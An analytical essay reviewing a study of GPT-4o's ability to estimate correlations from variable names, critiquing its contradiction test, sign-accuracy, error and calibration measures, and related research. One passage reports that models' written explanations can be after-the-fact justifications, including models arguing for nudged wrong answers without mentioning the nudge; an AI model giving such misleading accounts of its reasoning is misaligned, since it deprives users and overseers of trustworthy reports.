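As a baseline, Gong and Castro Fernandez used a uniform prior.

| Measure | GPT-4o's prior | Uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| Sign accuracy | 95.2% (80 of 84) | 46.4% (39 of 84) |
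| Mean absolute error | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Information content (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0.69 |

The difference in information content means that the density at the reversed correlation was typically about 1.5 times as high under GPT-4o's prior as under the uniform prior. Coverage was about 93% for both priors.

With only 84 pairs, the sign accuracy is somewhat uncertain. The Wilson interval, a standard formula that works well for shares close to 100%, gives a range for the underlying rate:

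$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is 80/84, $n$ is 84, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval, which gives (0.975 ± 0.051) / 1.046, or about 88% to 98%. The real uncertainty is a little larger, because the formula assumes that the pairs are independent, which isn't quite true. The catalogue in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* gives the pair of horsepower and acceleration a weight of one quarter, apparently because other pairs come from the same data on cars.

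The uniform prior has no preferred sign, so its 46.4% is close to chance and is a poor comparison for a test of memory. A model that ignored the context and repeated its earlier answers would score 0 out of 84, because the researchers had chosen only pairs whose real sign it knew. A model that reversed its usual answer whenever it read about an invented world would score 84 out of 84 without understanding any of the contexts. GPT-4o's score of 80 is clearly incompatible with repeating earlier answers, but it is close to what automatic reversal would achieve.

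Gong and Castro Fernandez describe the result as a slight drop from 100% sign accuracy in the original contexts. But the 100% follows from how they selected the pairs, so it isn't a finding about the model.

### The horsepower example

GPT-4o got four signs wrong, and the researchers attribute two of these errors to failures of reasoning. The one they describe in detail concerns the correlation between a car's horsepower and its acceleration time, the number of seconds it takes to reach 100 km/h. In real cars this correlation is negative, because more powerful cars need less time.

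Gemini invented a world in which cars have unstable, experimental engines. More horsepower raises the risk of catastrophic failure, so drivers accelerate slowly to avoid an explosion. The correlation between horsepower and the time taken to reach 100 km/h should therefore be positive, but GPT-4o predicted a negative one.

Its explanation starts from the correct premise that drivers of powerful cars would accelerate cautiously, which "would lead to longer 0–100 km/h acceleration times", while drivers of weaker cars could accelerate more quickly. Horsepower and acceleration time would then rise together, which is a positive correlation, but the conclusion is that there is probably "a strong negative correlation between horsepower and acceleration time".

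In its explanation, the model correctly turns slower acceleration into a longer time, but then gives the wrong sign for the relationship it has just described. This doesn't fit the account of Gong and Castro Fernandez, in which the model correctly linked more horsepower to slower acceleration but failed at the last step of turning slower acceleration into a longer time.

The diagnosis has a more basic problem. The required format put the coefficient before the explanation, and each token GPT-4o writes can depend only on the text before it. GPT-4o had therefore written a negative number before it wrote anything about cautious drivers. The explanation may be an after-the-fact justification of that number, which would account for why four sensible sentences point to a positive correlation but the conclusion matches the negative coefficient.

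Other research suggests that it matters whether a model gives its reasoning before or after its answer. In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) had a small left-to-right model, Qwen2.5-7B, solve problems in both orders. Answering first lowered its accuracy by up to 67%, and it then solved only about 23% of a set of school mathematics problems. The effect is probably smaller here, because GPT-4o is a much stronger model and choosing a sign takes fewer steps than most of those problems. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reviews earlier studies of explanations that models write after the fact. In one, researchers nudged models towards wrong answers, and the models produced plausible arguments for those answers without mentioning the nudge.

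If we set the explanation aside, the negative coefficient could have arisen in at least three ways. GPT-4o may have ignored the context and repeated the real-world association. It may have worked out the new relationship but chosen the wrong sign. Or it may have followed the context but misread the variable. The column is called "acceleration", and if that means how quickly a car speeds up, a negative correlation is correct in a world where powerful cars accelerate slowly. In that case, GPT-4o would have used the context successfully and made the error only because the column name was confusing.

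One answer can't show which of these happened, but further tests could. Renaming the column "seconds to reach 100 km/h" would remove the ambiguity. Asking for the explanation first would show whether the model gets the sign right when it reasons before answering. The token probabilities would also help, because if the model was uncertain about the sign, it should have given the minus sign a probability well below 100%.

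The number probably came first for a practical reason. The Logit-based Calibrated Prior depends on the probabilities of the coefficient's tokens. If the model had already written an explanation that ended in "a strong positive correlation", nearly all the probability would go to positive numbers, and the prior would reflect that one explanation instead of the model's overall uncertainty. Sampling many explanations and averaging the resulting distributions could avoid this, but would require more compute.

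GPT-4o chose the signs in its 80 correct answers without first writing down any reasoning, so any inference it made took place inside the network. It might well have done better if it had written the explanation first. But the high score could also mean that the contexts required very little inference.

### From a changed sign to reasoning

Gong and Castro Fernandez conclude that GPT-4o isn't merely recalling memorised correlations. Part of this conclusion is well supported. A model that relied on stored associations would have given the same signs as before, but GPT-4o changed 80 of its signs. That is far too many to be due to chance, so the prompt must have changed its answers.

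It is less clear which part of the prompt reversed the signs. Besides a new context, the prompt for the invented worlds included a statement that the setting was hypothetical and an instruction to use it. Isolating the effect of the context would require running this prompt with an ordinary description of the real world and checking that the signs match those from the original prompt. The paper doesn't report such a control.

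Even if the context changed the model's estimate, that doesn't show that the model reasoned from it. Zou and Liu are more cautious about a related experiment, in which a model's estimates followed the descriptions of variables after the researchers swapped those descriptions. They call the result "description-dependence, not reasoning". That phrase also fairly describes what the contradiction test establishes directly. Showing that the model reasoned requires ruling out easier ways of arriving at the new sign.

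### Contexts that nearly state the answer

A model could most easily get the sign of the correlation directly from the wording of the context. One sentence in the horsepower context begins with "more horsepower" and ends with drivers who accelerate slowly, so someone who knew nothing about engines could tell the direction of the relationship. Gemini wasn't allowed to mention the correlation, but it could still write that more of one thing leads to less of another, which is almost the same thing.

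The country without freezers is an example of a less direct context. If the prompt states only that the kiosks have no freezers, the model has to infer that ice cream sales fall as the temperature rises.

A model that takes the sign of a relationship from a statement in the context is still using the context, and this is useful. If the description of a real table explains that more powerful engines make drivers slow down, an analyst wants the model to take this into account. But most descriptions of real tables don't state the direction of a relationship, and a test with contexts that do state it can't measure how the model handles descriptions that don't.

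Results from a harder test suggest that the directness of the context matters a great deal. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning*, gave GPT-4o a premise and asked it a yes-or-no question about cause and effect. For example, they told it to assume that excessive rain causes deserts to expand, and asked whether excessive rain promotes the growth of cacti. The model had to accept the false premise and combine it with its knowledge that cacti grow in deserts. When the premise contradicted its prior knowledge, its accuracy was close to 50%, no better than guessing. Asking it to think step by step didn't solve the problem.

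The same family of model reversed 95% of correlations in one study and did no better than chance in another. The difference may partly reflect flaws in the harder test. For instance, heavy rain might not help cacti even in a world where it enlarged deserts, so "no" is a defensible answer. But the prompts also differ in how much of the answer they contain. The context given to Gemini directly links horsepower to slow acceleration, while the premise about rain doesn't mention cacti.

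The form of the statement seems to matter as well. Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025), in *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, asked 11 models, including GPT-4o, whether conclusions followed logically from given premises. On average, the models were right 72% of the time when the content agreed with their knowledge and 58% of the time when it conflicted, for instance when it implied that pigs are birds. The gap was minimal for simple chains such as "if A then B, and if B then C", but exceeded 30 percentage points for some forms that involve negation.

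The horsepower context is a simple chain of this kind, in which more power leads to more danger, which leads to slower driving. If the other 83 are similar, the contradiction test mostly uses the kind of argument on which conflicts with a model's knowledge affect it least. The one error that the researchers describe in full involves acceleration time, which is a reversed measure because a high value means a slow car. Such variables resemble negation, and contexts with more of them would make a tougher test.

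One could fairly easily measure how much the contexts reveal the answers by giving them to a very small language model, or to a program that only looks for words such as "more", "less" and "slowly" near the names of the variables. If either also got most of the signs right, GPT-4o's 95.2% would be weak evidence of reasoning. Another option is to sort the contexts by the number of facts the reader has to add and check whether accuracy falls as the number rises.

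### Words that trigger the right answer

A model could also arrive at the new sign by responding to individual words. Li, Yu and Ettinger (2023), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, found that this explained many apparent successes of earlier language models. They tested five models on short passages about invented situations. In one, cats are vegetarians, and the researchers compared the probabilities that each model assigned to "fish" and "cabbages" as the food families would give their cats.

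In a large set of such passages, GPT-3 preferred the answer that fitted the invented situation 71.3% of the time. When the passage correctly described cats as carnivores, it preferred cabbages only 2.5% of the time. This difference could reflect reasoning from a false premise, or the model might simply have learned that "cabbages" is more likely to appear near "vegetarians", whatever the passage is about.

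To separate these explanations, Li and colleagues kept the premise about vegetarian cats but began the next sentence with "In reality", which makes fish the right answer again even though the word "vegetarians" is still there. The phrase barely changed most models' answers. RoBERTa, the model Trummer used to predict correlations from column names, preferred cabbages 61.4% of the time without the phrase and 57.3% with it. GPT-3's rate fell from 71.3% to 28.0%, so the phrase did affect its answers. On a smaller set of passages from psychology experiments, its rate fell only from 68.8% to 56.2%.

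A follow-up experiment showed that GPT-3's understanding was fragile. The passages described an unspecified kind of pet, so knowledge about cats couldn't help. If a passage begins "if the pet had loved vegetables", the pet evidently doesn't love them, and people probably feed it fish. If it begins "because the pet loved vegetables", they probably feed it cabbages. GPT-3 rated fish as more likely than cabbages in 34.8% of the first kind of passage and 27.3% of the second, a modest difference in the right direction. When the researchers added "rather than meat" after "vegetables", which doesn't change the right answer in either case, the figures rose to 48.5% and 47.0%. Mentioning meat had made fish more likely in both kinds of passage, and the difference between them had almost disappeared.

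These results show that a model can score highly on invented situations by reacting to single words. They aren't evidence that GPT-4o passed the contradiction test this way, because the models tested date from 2022 or earlier and GPT-4o is much better at understanding such sentences. The experiments also provide a control that would work equally well for correlations. One could describe the unstable engines as the plot of a film and then ask for the correlation in a table of real cars. A model that understands the prompt should return to a negative correlation, while one that reacts to "horsepower" and "slowly" should stay with a positive one.

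Wording can also be a cue that the usual answer is wrong. The prompt's warning about Earth is one such cue, and the horsepower context's opening, "Imagine a world", is another. These cues might lead a model to predict a reversal, since people rarely invent a world to ask about a relationship that is the same in ours.

The horsepower example is weak evidence against this explanation. A model that automatically reversed its answers would have correctly predicted a positive correlation, but a model that reversed them only most of the time could still have failed on this pair.

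Telling GPT-4o that a context may differ from Earth may also help it simply by making clear that it should set aside what it knows about real cars. It would then still have to work out the new relationship from the context. Similarly, Joishy and colleagues found that models reasoned better from false premises if they first had to judge whether a statement was believable. This narrowed the gap between the two kinds of problem from 14 to 7 percentage points.

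### Contexts that should not reverse the sign

All 84 contexts were meant to reverse the relationship, so it is impossible to distinguish a model that understands the contexts from one that always reverses it. Adding contexts with other correct answers would solve this problem.

The most useful addition would be a strange world in which the relationship stays the same. Suppose that cars run on a glowing purple crystal, and that larger engines burn it faster and produce more thrust. This world is as strange as the one with exploding engines, and the prompt could contain the same warning about Earth, but more powerful cars should still take less time to reach 100 km/h. A model that reverses its answer whenever it reads about an invented world would get this wrong.

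A context could also cancel the relationship. If a device in every car enforces the same gentle acceleration, horsepower no longer makes a difference, and the correlation should be close to zero. This would test whether the model can do more than choose between a positive and a negative correlation. Gemini could have written both kinds of context as easily as it wrote the reversals.

Yamin and colleagues also tested GPT-4o with premises that agreed with its knowledge, where it was right at least 90% of the time, and with premises irrelevant to the question, where it also did well. It evidently doesn't change its answer just because a prompt begins with an assumption. However, the examples in both groups are ordinary truths, such as the fact that excessive rain causes flooding, so they wouldn't have triggered a rule about invented worlds.

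### The choice of pairs

Gong and Castro Fernandez had good reason to use only pairs whose sign GPT-4o already got right. If the model wrongly labeled a negative correlation as positive, the same answer would be correct in the reversed world, and the model could give it without using the context.

The selection still limits the result to relationships the model has learned well, which might be unusually easy or hard to reverse. Li and colleagues argue that they are easier. Of their five models, GPT-3 had the best knowledge of the real world and was also the best at following a context that contradicted it. Within each model, they report correlations of 0.61 to 0.91 between how strong its knowledge of an item was and how strongly it preferred the counterfactual answer.

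These correlations are hard to interpret. The paper describes both strengths as the difference between the log-probabilities of the counterfactual and the real-world answer. If the researchers subtracted them in the same order both times, a high correlation would mean that a model that favours cabbages without any context also favours them in the invented world. That would be unsurprising, and it would suggest that strong knowledge of the real world makes a reversal harder. Comparing the models doesn't resolve this, because GPT-3 was also by far the largest of the five.

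The results of Yamin and colleagues and of Joishy and colleagues suggest that well-known relationships are harder to override. If so, the selection made the contradiction test harder and the 95.2% more impressive. A better design would include pairs that GPT-4o got wrong or was unsure about, and measure whether each estimate moves in the direction the context implies.

### Has the model memorised the pairs?

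The Cause-Effect Pairs are well known among causality researchers, and there is some evidence that language models have memorised parts of the collection. The survey *Emerging Synergies in Causality and Deep Generative Models* (2023) summarises a test in which Kıcıman and colleagues gave a model the first columns of a row, including its number and the names of the variables, and asked it to fill in the rest. GPT-4 reproduced 61% of the remaining cells and 25% of the rows without error. The older GPT-3.5 reproduced 58% of the cells and 19% of the rows.

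The models had probably memorized the collection's catalogue rather than the measurements themselves. The catalogue in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* lists the two variables in each pair, the data set they come from, which one is the cause, and a weight, but it doesn't list correlations. From the catalogue alone, a model could learn that horsepower affects acceleration, but not how strongly the two are correlated or whether the correlation is positive or negative.

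Memorisation is a bigger problem for the collection's intended task, which is to identify the cause in each pair. *Causal Parrots* (2023) warns that a model's high accuracy on these pairs doesn't imply that it can do causal inference. The paper also notes that the collection's creators don't guarantee that all the causal labels are correct. Correlations don't have this second problem, because anyone can calculate them from the data.

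Models' memory of other causal benchmarks seems to depend on how famous the benchmarks are. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) reports that models could reconstruct the links in widely used causal diagrams very accurately from the list of variables alone. This isn't clear evidence of memorisation, because a model could draw an arrow from smoking to lung cancer from general medical knowledge, without ever having seen the diagram. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) used a stricter test, giving OpenAI's gpt-5-nano only the name of each diagram and asking for all the links. The model reproduced a famous textbook example about lung disease almost perfectly, but showed little or no memory of four others.

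Memorisation of the pairs is not a serious objection to the contradiction test itself. It could help GPT-4o get the original sign right, but that sign is wrong in the invented world. Strong memorisation of the real data would, if anything, make the model less likely to change its answer.

### Evidence from newer models

Gong and Castro Fernandez ran the test only on GPT-4o, which is now more than two years old, and nobody appears to have repeated it on a current model. Newer models, especially those that reason at length before answering, would probably get more of the signs right. But GPT-4o made only four errors, and even a score of 84 out of 84 would be open to the same objections, so improving the contexts would be more informative than using a better model.

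The closest recent experiment reverses a relationship with data instead of a story. Ma and colleagues, who studied how variable names help models predict numbers, gave five models examples in which two input variables had swapped their usual roles. A positive score means that the predictions follow the roles implied by the names, and a negative score means that they follow the swapped roles. With meaningful names, the score was 0.89 with no examples and fell to −0.24 after five contradictory examples. When the researchers removed the names, five examples brought the score to −0.86.

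The names therefore made the new relationship harder to learn, but the models still learned it. In four of the five models, the shift was consistent with Bayesian updating. This is more informative than a change of sign, because it measures how much weight the models give to memory and to context. It also avoids some of the problems with Gemini's stories, since a few rows of numbers contain no statement of the new direction or of a change in the world.

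## What sign accuracy and error can show

Gong and Castro Fernandez used sign accuracy and mean absolute error to score estimates for both the real correlations and the invented worlds. For the invented worlds, the reference value was the real correlation with its sign reversed, and this choice affects which answers score well.

### What each measure can rule out

For each pair of variables $i$, let $r_i$ be the reference correlation and $\hat r_i$ the model's estimate. Gong and Castro Fernandez use the mode of the prior as the estimate, which is the value where the density is highest. For $n$ pairs,

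$$\text{sign accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\hat r_i\, r_i > 0], \qquad \text{mean absolute error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\hat r_i - r_i|.$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[\,\cdot\,]$ is 1 if the two values have the same sign and 0 otherwise, so an estimate of exactly zero counts as wrong.

GPT-4o's sign accuracy of 78.8% on 2,096 pairs rules out random guessing, which would almost never exceed 54%. It also rules out always answering with a positive number, because about half of the benchmark's correlations are negative. Gong and Castro Fernandez ensured this by dividing the range from −1 to 1 into ten equal bands and drawing 200 Kaggle correlations from each. On ordinary tables, that strategy could score well if most columns rise together.

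The mean absolute error can show that a model's estimates contain some information about the strength of relationships. Always answering zero would give an error of about 0.5 on this benchmark, and GPT-4o's error was 0.26. A stricter test is to compare GPT-4o with a method that uses only the direction of each relationship and always answers 0.5 or −0.5. If strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this method's error would be 0.25 with every sign right. With 21% of the signs wrong, as for GPT-4o, its error would be at least 0.29, even if all the mistakes fell on the weakest correlations, where a wrong sign adds least to the error. Replacing 0.5 with another fixed size would not lower this minimum. GPT-4o's estimates must therefore contain some information about strength as well as direction.

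### Strong correlations are easier

GPT-4o's sign accuracy was lowest for correlations near −0.15, rose sharply beyond about 0.3 in either direction, and was nearly perfect from 0.7. The low point could be negative because the model tends to give a positive answer when it is uncertain. Its estimates were best for strong positive correlations and worst for moderate negative ones, around −0.5.

An average over all pairs therefore depends on how many pairs are strong. The table illustrates this with made-up accuracies that roughly follow the reported pattern.

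| Strength of the correlation | Assumed sign accuracy | Even mix | Mostly weak | Mostly strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 55% | 20% | 50% | 5% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 65% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 82% | 20% | 15% | 15% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 94% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 99% | 20% | 5% | 50% |
| **Overall sign accuracy** | | **79%** | **67%** | **90%** |

The same model could score 67% or 90%, depending on which pairs it is tested on. Gong and Castro Fernandez drew their Kaggle pairs from a pool of 7,045 correlations, after removing those that weren't statistically significant or had uninformative names. That pool leaned towards strong correlations, so a random sample from it would probably have given a higher score than 78.8%. An analyst who asks about every pair of columns in an ordinary table should expect a score below 78.8%.

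The mix also changes what counts as a small error. In the mostly weak mix, always answering zero would give an error of only about 0.30, so a low error there means little unless it is clearly below that. A similar problem arises when researchers use language models to simulate the effect of an intervention on people, and count a simulation as successful if its effect is within a set margin of the human one. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) shows that when the true human effect is within that margin of zero, always predicting no effect passes at least as often, on average, as any simulation that doesn't respond to the intervention.

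### Estimates closer to zero

GPT-4o also underestimated the size of strong correlations, both positive and negative. Gong and Castro Fernandez attribute this to the model giving conservative estimates when it has no data.

That may be right, but even an ideal forecaster would show the same pattern. Suppose two pairs of variables seem equally strongly related from their descriptions, but their real correlations are 0.9 and 0.5. The best estimate for both is 0.7. If we sort the results by the real correlation, the forecaster underestimates the strong one and overestimates the moderate one. If we sort them by the forecaster's estimate, the average correlation among pairs rated 0.7 is 0.7. The second way of sorting would show whether GPT-4o is too cautious, but the paper reports only the first.

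Smoothing the prior may also cause part of the effect. Its bell curves are 0.4 wide, so nearby candidates blend together. If the model gives 0.9 a probability of 60% and 0.5 a probability of 40%, the mode of the smoothed prior is about 0.75 rather than 0.9. Since no candidate can exceed 1, blending tends to pull strong estimates towards zero.

### Coefficients in causal models

Assessing sign and size separately is also useful for coefficients in causal models. In *Linear-LLM-SCM*, Yamaoka, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) had language models estimate the coefficients of linear structural causal models. Such a model consists of a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, and an equation for each variable that adds up its direct causes, each multiplied by a coefficient. The researchers gave the language models the arrows and the variables' descriptions, units and permitted ranges,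 but no data. They compared the estimates with published coefficients for seven diagrams, on subjects from food security to earthquake damage.

They used four measures. Let $\beta_j$ be the list of published coefficients for the causes of variable $j$, $\hat\beta_j$ the model's list, and $\|\cdot\|$ the length of a list, meaning the square root of its sum of squares. Then

$$M_1 = \sqrt{\sum_j \|\hat\beta_j - \beta_j\|^2}, \qquad M_2 = \sqrt{\sum_j \left\| \frac{\hat\beta_j}{\|\hat\beta_j\|} - \frac{\beta_j}{\|\beta_j\|} \right\|^2}.$$

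$M_1$ is the raw distance between the two sets of coefficients. $M_2$ first scales each list to a length of 1, so it compares only the signs and relative sizes of the coefficients. $M_3$ does the same but leaves out variables with a single cause. $M_4$ counts the variables with several causes for which the model correctly orders the coefficients from lowest to highest. Lower is better for the first three measures, and higher is better for $M_4$.

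The raw distance can be misleading because it depends on units. On a diagram about credit card spending, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had an $M_1$ of about 148,000 and Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B had one of about 2,500, which makes Gemini look 60 times worse. But on $M_3$, Gemini scored 1.00 and Llama scored 2.05. Correlations avoid this problem because they have no units.

Comparing $M_2$ with $M_3$ also reveals some sign errors. When a variable has only one cause, scaling reduces its coefficient to 1 or −1, so the variable adds nothing to the sum in $M_2$ if the sign is right and 4 if it is wrong. On the food security diagram, Llama 3.3 70B scored 2.04 on $M_2$ and 0.40 on $M_3$. The squares of these numbers differ by 4.0, which means the model got one such sign wrong. The smaller Llama scored 0.45 on both, so it made no such error. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did best on this diagram, with an $M_3$ of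 0.11. On average it put 0.96 variables per run in the right order, compared with 0.50 for Gemini and none for either Llama.

Gemini and GPT-5.4 each had the lowest (best) $M_3$ on three of the seven diagrams. The three larger models' answers varied noticeably over 25 runs, even at a temperature of zero, which is meant to make answers repeatable. When Yamaoka and colleagues added a false arrow to the credit card diagram, Gemini's $M_3$ rose from 1.00 to between 1.24 and 1.99, while GPT-5.4's fell from 1.96 to between 0.90 and 1.74. GPT-5.4's improvement despite the false information suggests that these scores depend heavily on details of the prompt.

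These results support some caution about size, but they don't show how close the models are to guessing, because the researchers compare the models only with one another. They also had to turn off GPT-5.4's reasoning to set its temperature, which may have lowered its scores. Part of the error may come from models estimating each variable's effect on its own, as Zou and Liu found for regression coefficients.

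### When the negated correlation serves as the truth

Gong and Castro Fernandez acknowledge that $-r_i$, their reference value for each invented world, is approximate. Gemini's short contexts contain little information about how strong the new relationship should be.

For example, suppose three real correlations are 0.8, 0.5 and −0.3, and a model originally estimated them at 0.7, 0.6 and −0.4. The reference values in the invented worlds are then −0.8, −0.5 and 0.3. In the last column of the table, the invented mechanisms are instead assumed to be weak, with true values of −0.3, −0.2 and 0.1.

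| How the model responds | Its answers | Signs right | Mean error, negated reference | Mean error, weak mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its original estimates | 0.7, 0.6, −0.4 | 0 of 3 | 1.10 | 0.77 |
| Negates its original estimates | −0.7, −0.6, 0.4 | 3 of 3 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| Always answers 0.7 in the stated direction | −0.7, −0.7, 0.7 | 3 of 3 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Reasons that the mechanism is weak | −0.3, −0.2, 0.1 | 3 of 3 | 0.33 | 0 |

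Both measures show when a model repeats its original estimates. Its error is large because, when the original sign was right, the error equals the absolute value of the estimate plus that of the negated correlation. For the first pair, the error is 0.7 + 0.8, or 1.5.

Sign accuracy doesn't distinguish the other three responses. With the negated reference, the error ranks them in the wrong order if the mechanism really is weak. The model that reasons carefully about the invented world then has the largest error of the three, and the one that merely changes its signs has the smallest. A model that negates its estimates has the same error as it had in the real world, since $|(-\hat r_i) - (-r_i)| = |\hat r_i - r_i|$.

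GPT-4o's error in the invented worlds was 0.30. A model that kept its original estimates would have had a much higher error, but this result doesn't show whether GPT-4o flipped signs, used a standard size or reasoned about strength. A lower error might not have been better evidence of reasoning, because nobody knows how strong the relationships in those worlds should be.

### Contexts with different correct answers

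Researchers could add contexts that strengthen or weaken a relationship, as well as ones that preserve or cancel it. With several contexts for each pair of variables, they wouldn't need exact reference values to check whether the model's estimates are in the right order.

Research on everyday causal reasoning offers a precedent. *Exploring Defeasibility in Causal Reasoning* (Cui, Milikic and colleagues, 2024) collected about 11,000 facts that support statements of cause and effect and about 11,000 that weaken them. For example, the claim that an earthquake leads to a country's economic decline is more plausible if rebuilding is expensive and less plausible if neighbouring countries give generous help. A good measure of causal strength should rise when a supporting fact is added and fall when a weakening one is added.

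They used these additions to test automatic measures of causal strength. One measure, based on which words occur together, correctly rose for 83.1% of the supporting facts but correctly fell for only 17.5% of the weakening ones. It tended to rise whichever kind they added. A test with only supporting facts would have made it seem accurate, just as a test with only reversals favours a model that always flips the sign.

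Language models are worse at ranking contexts by strength than at getting their direction right. In *Nuance Matters*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2024) gave models one supporting and one weakening fact for each cause and effect, and had them write two weaker and two stronger facts of each kind. The models then ranked all ten. GPT-4o ranked a supporting fact above a weakening one in 96% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. Within each group, it reproduced its own intended order in only about 66% of comparisons for supporting facts and 61% for weakening ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best of the 21 models at ordering facts within each group, with about 80% and 72%. All these models date from 2024 or earlier. The test compares each model's ranking with its own earlier judgement, so it measures consistency rather than correctness.

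Newer models also respond reliably to the direction of new information. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, tested 15 setups, including recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models estimated the probability of a statement, such as that it had rained, after reading a sentence that supported or weakened it. With $p_+$ as the estimate after a supporting sentence and $p_-$ as the estimate after a weakening one, the average movement in the right direction is

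$$s = \frac{(p_+ - p_0) + (p_0 - p_-)}{2} = \frac{p_+ - p_-}{2}.$$

The original estimate $p_0$ cancels out. The average of $s$ ranged from 16 to 29 percentage points across the setups. But the data set gives only the direction of each change, so Jhang makes no claim about whether the models moved too much or too little. Testing correlations with contexts of varying strength would have the same limitation unless the contexts came with exact reference values.

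### Simulated worlds with a known answer

A researcher can get an exact reference value by inventing the world as a set of equations and then describing it in words. For the car with the unstable engine, let $H$ be horsepower and $T$ the time to reach 100 km/h, and suppose that

$$T = (c - 0.6)\,H + 0.8\,E.$$

Here $H$ and the random influence $E$ are independent, and each has a standard deviation of 1. The −0.6 is the effect of power alone, which shortens the time, and $c$ measures how much more cautiously people drive powerful cars. With $k = c - 0.6$, the correlation between $H$ and $T$ is $k/\sqrt{k^2 + 0.64}$.

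| World | $c$ | Correlation | Correct change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cars | 0 | −0.60 | |
| People drive powerful cars more aggressively | −0.3 | −0.75 | −0.15 |
| People are slightly cautious in powerful cars | 0.3 | −0.35 | +0.25 |
| Caution exactly offsets the extra power | 0.6 | 0 | +0.60 |
| Caution outweighs the extra power | 1.2 | +0.60 | +1.20 |

The description in the prompt is hard to write. Including the equation turns the task into a calculation, but if the prompt describes people only as "slightly cautious", an answer of −0.45 may be as reasonable as −0.35.

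*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem with probabilities instead of correlations. The researchers built three simulated worlds, including one about companies that may default on their debts. A fixed rule decides each outcome from a set of factors, and a short memo describes only some of them. The researchers can calculate a company's exact chance of default by adding up the probabilities of all the hidden possibilities consistent with its memo. Because a memo alone doesn't explain how the world works, they also gave the models examples with known outcomes (25 labelled memos in the main comparison). *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) instead has a model run experiments in 22 simulated worlds with altered laws of motion.

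Both approaches have a correct answer that the model can't have memorized, but they test learning from data more than understanding a description. Zou and Liu stayed closer to a verbal description by naming a physical or economic setting and withholding its formula. Their model derived the signs of the coefficients more accurately than the sizes.

### Comparing the change with the correct change

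With exact reference values, one can also measure whether a model changes its estimate by the right amount. Let $\Delta_i$ be the correct change between the ordinary and the altered world and $\hat\Delta_i$ the change in the model's estimate. Fitting the line

$$\hat\Delta_i = a + b\,\Delta_i$$

gives a slope $b$ of 1 and an intercept $a$ of 0 for a model that always changes its estimate correctly. A model that makes only half of each correct change has a slope of 0.5.

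Suppose a model estimates −0.7 for ordinary cars and +0.7 in all four altered worlds. Its estimate changes by 1.4 each time, whatever the correct change is, so the slope is 0 and the intercept is 1.4. A model that never changes its estimate has a slope and intercept of 0. But this measure works only if the contexts have different effects. In the earlier example with three reversals, the model that only negates its estimates has a slope of 1.05, which looks almost perfect.

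Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, used a slope of this kind to compare changes in a model's probabilities with the changes expected from Bayes' theorem, which they calculated from the model's own probabilities. For example, they measured how much a person's mention of liking social observers changed the model's relative probabilities that Jane Austen or Shakespeare was that person's favourite author. For the ten models they list in detail, the changes were in the right direction in 64 to 76% of cases, but the slopes were only 0.30 to 0.48, meaning the changes were generally much too small. The models were small and had only been pretrained, so these figures may not apply to current models.

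A model's starting estimate limits how far it can move. Suppose a model estimates 0.95 for a correlation that is really 0.7, and a new context should raise the correlation by 0.2, to 0.9. The model can raise its estimate by at most 0.05, because a correlation cannot exceed 1. Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, analyse this problem for forecasts of real events, where researchers measure how quickly a model's probability rises as it receives more evidence. They recommend taking the starting estimate into account and reporting the change as a share of the largest change possible from that estimate.

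Jenkins and Cardei's experiment also raises a concern about how Gemini wrote the contexts for the contradiction test. They had a language model write evidence for 40 questions with known outcomes, either with or without being told the outcome. Before seeing any evidence, seven forecasting models gave the actual outcome an average probability of 0.52. This rose to 0.69 with evidence from a writer that had been told the outcome, but only to 0.57 with evidence from one that hadn't. The slope was about four times as large when the writer had been told, although a check of the text found explicit leaks in only 1.67% of it. Jenkins and Cardei can't tell whether the writer hinted at the outcome when told it or found weaker evidence when not told.

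Gemini, too, had the intended answers when it wrote its contexts, and hints too subtle for the researchers' check to catch could have made the signs easier to predict. A researcher could avoid this by setting each world's equations first, then having a writer describe how that world works without knowing which correlation the model will have to estimate.

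## What calibration can show

Sign accuracy and absolute error use only the mode of a prior, so an estimate of 0.7 gets the same score whether the prior is narrow or wide. Calibration measures whether the prior's uncertainty matches its errors. Gong and Castro Fernandez need a well-calibrated prior for their filter, because an overconfident one makes ordinary correlations look surprising. They also count good calibration in the invented worlds as part of their evidence that GPT-4o reasons from context.

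### Coverage, width and information content

For each pair of variables $i$, let $l_i$ and $u_i$ be the ends of the prior's 95% interval and $r_i$ the reference correlation. For $n$ pairs,

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\,l_i \le r_i \le u_i\,], \qquad \text{average width} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (u_i - l_i).$$

Coverage should be close to 95%, but a program can achieve that without any knowledge. It could answer "between −1 and 1" for 19 of every 20 pairs and give a very narrow interval, such as 0.123 to 0.124, for the other. The uniform prior, which gives every pair the same interval of −0.95 to 0.95, covered 92.3% of the correlations in the benchmark, compared with 89.2% for the Logit-based Calibrated Prior.

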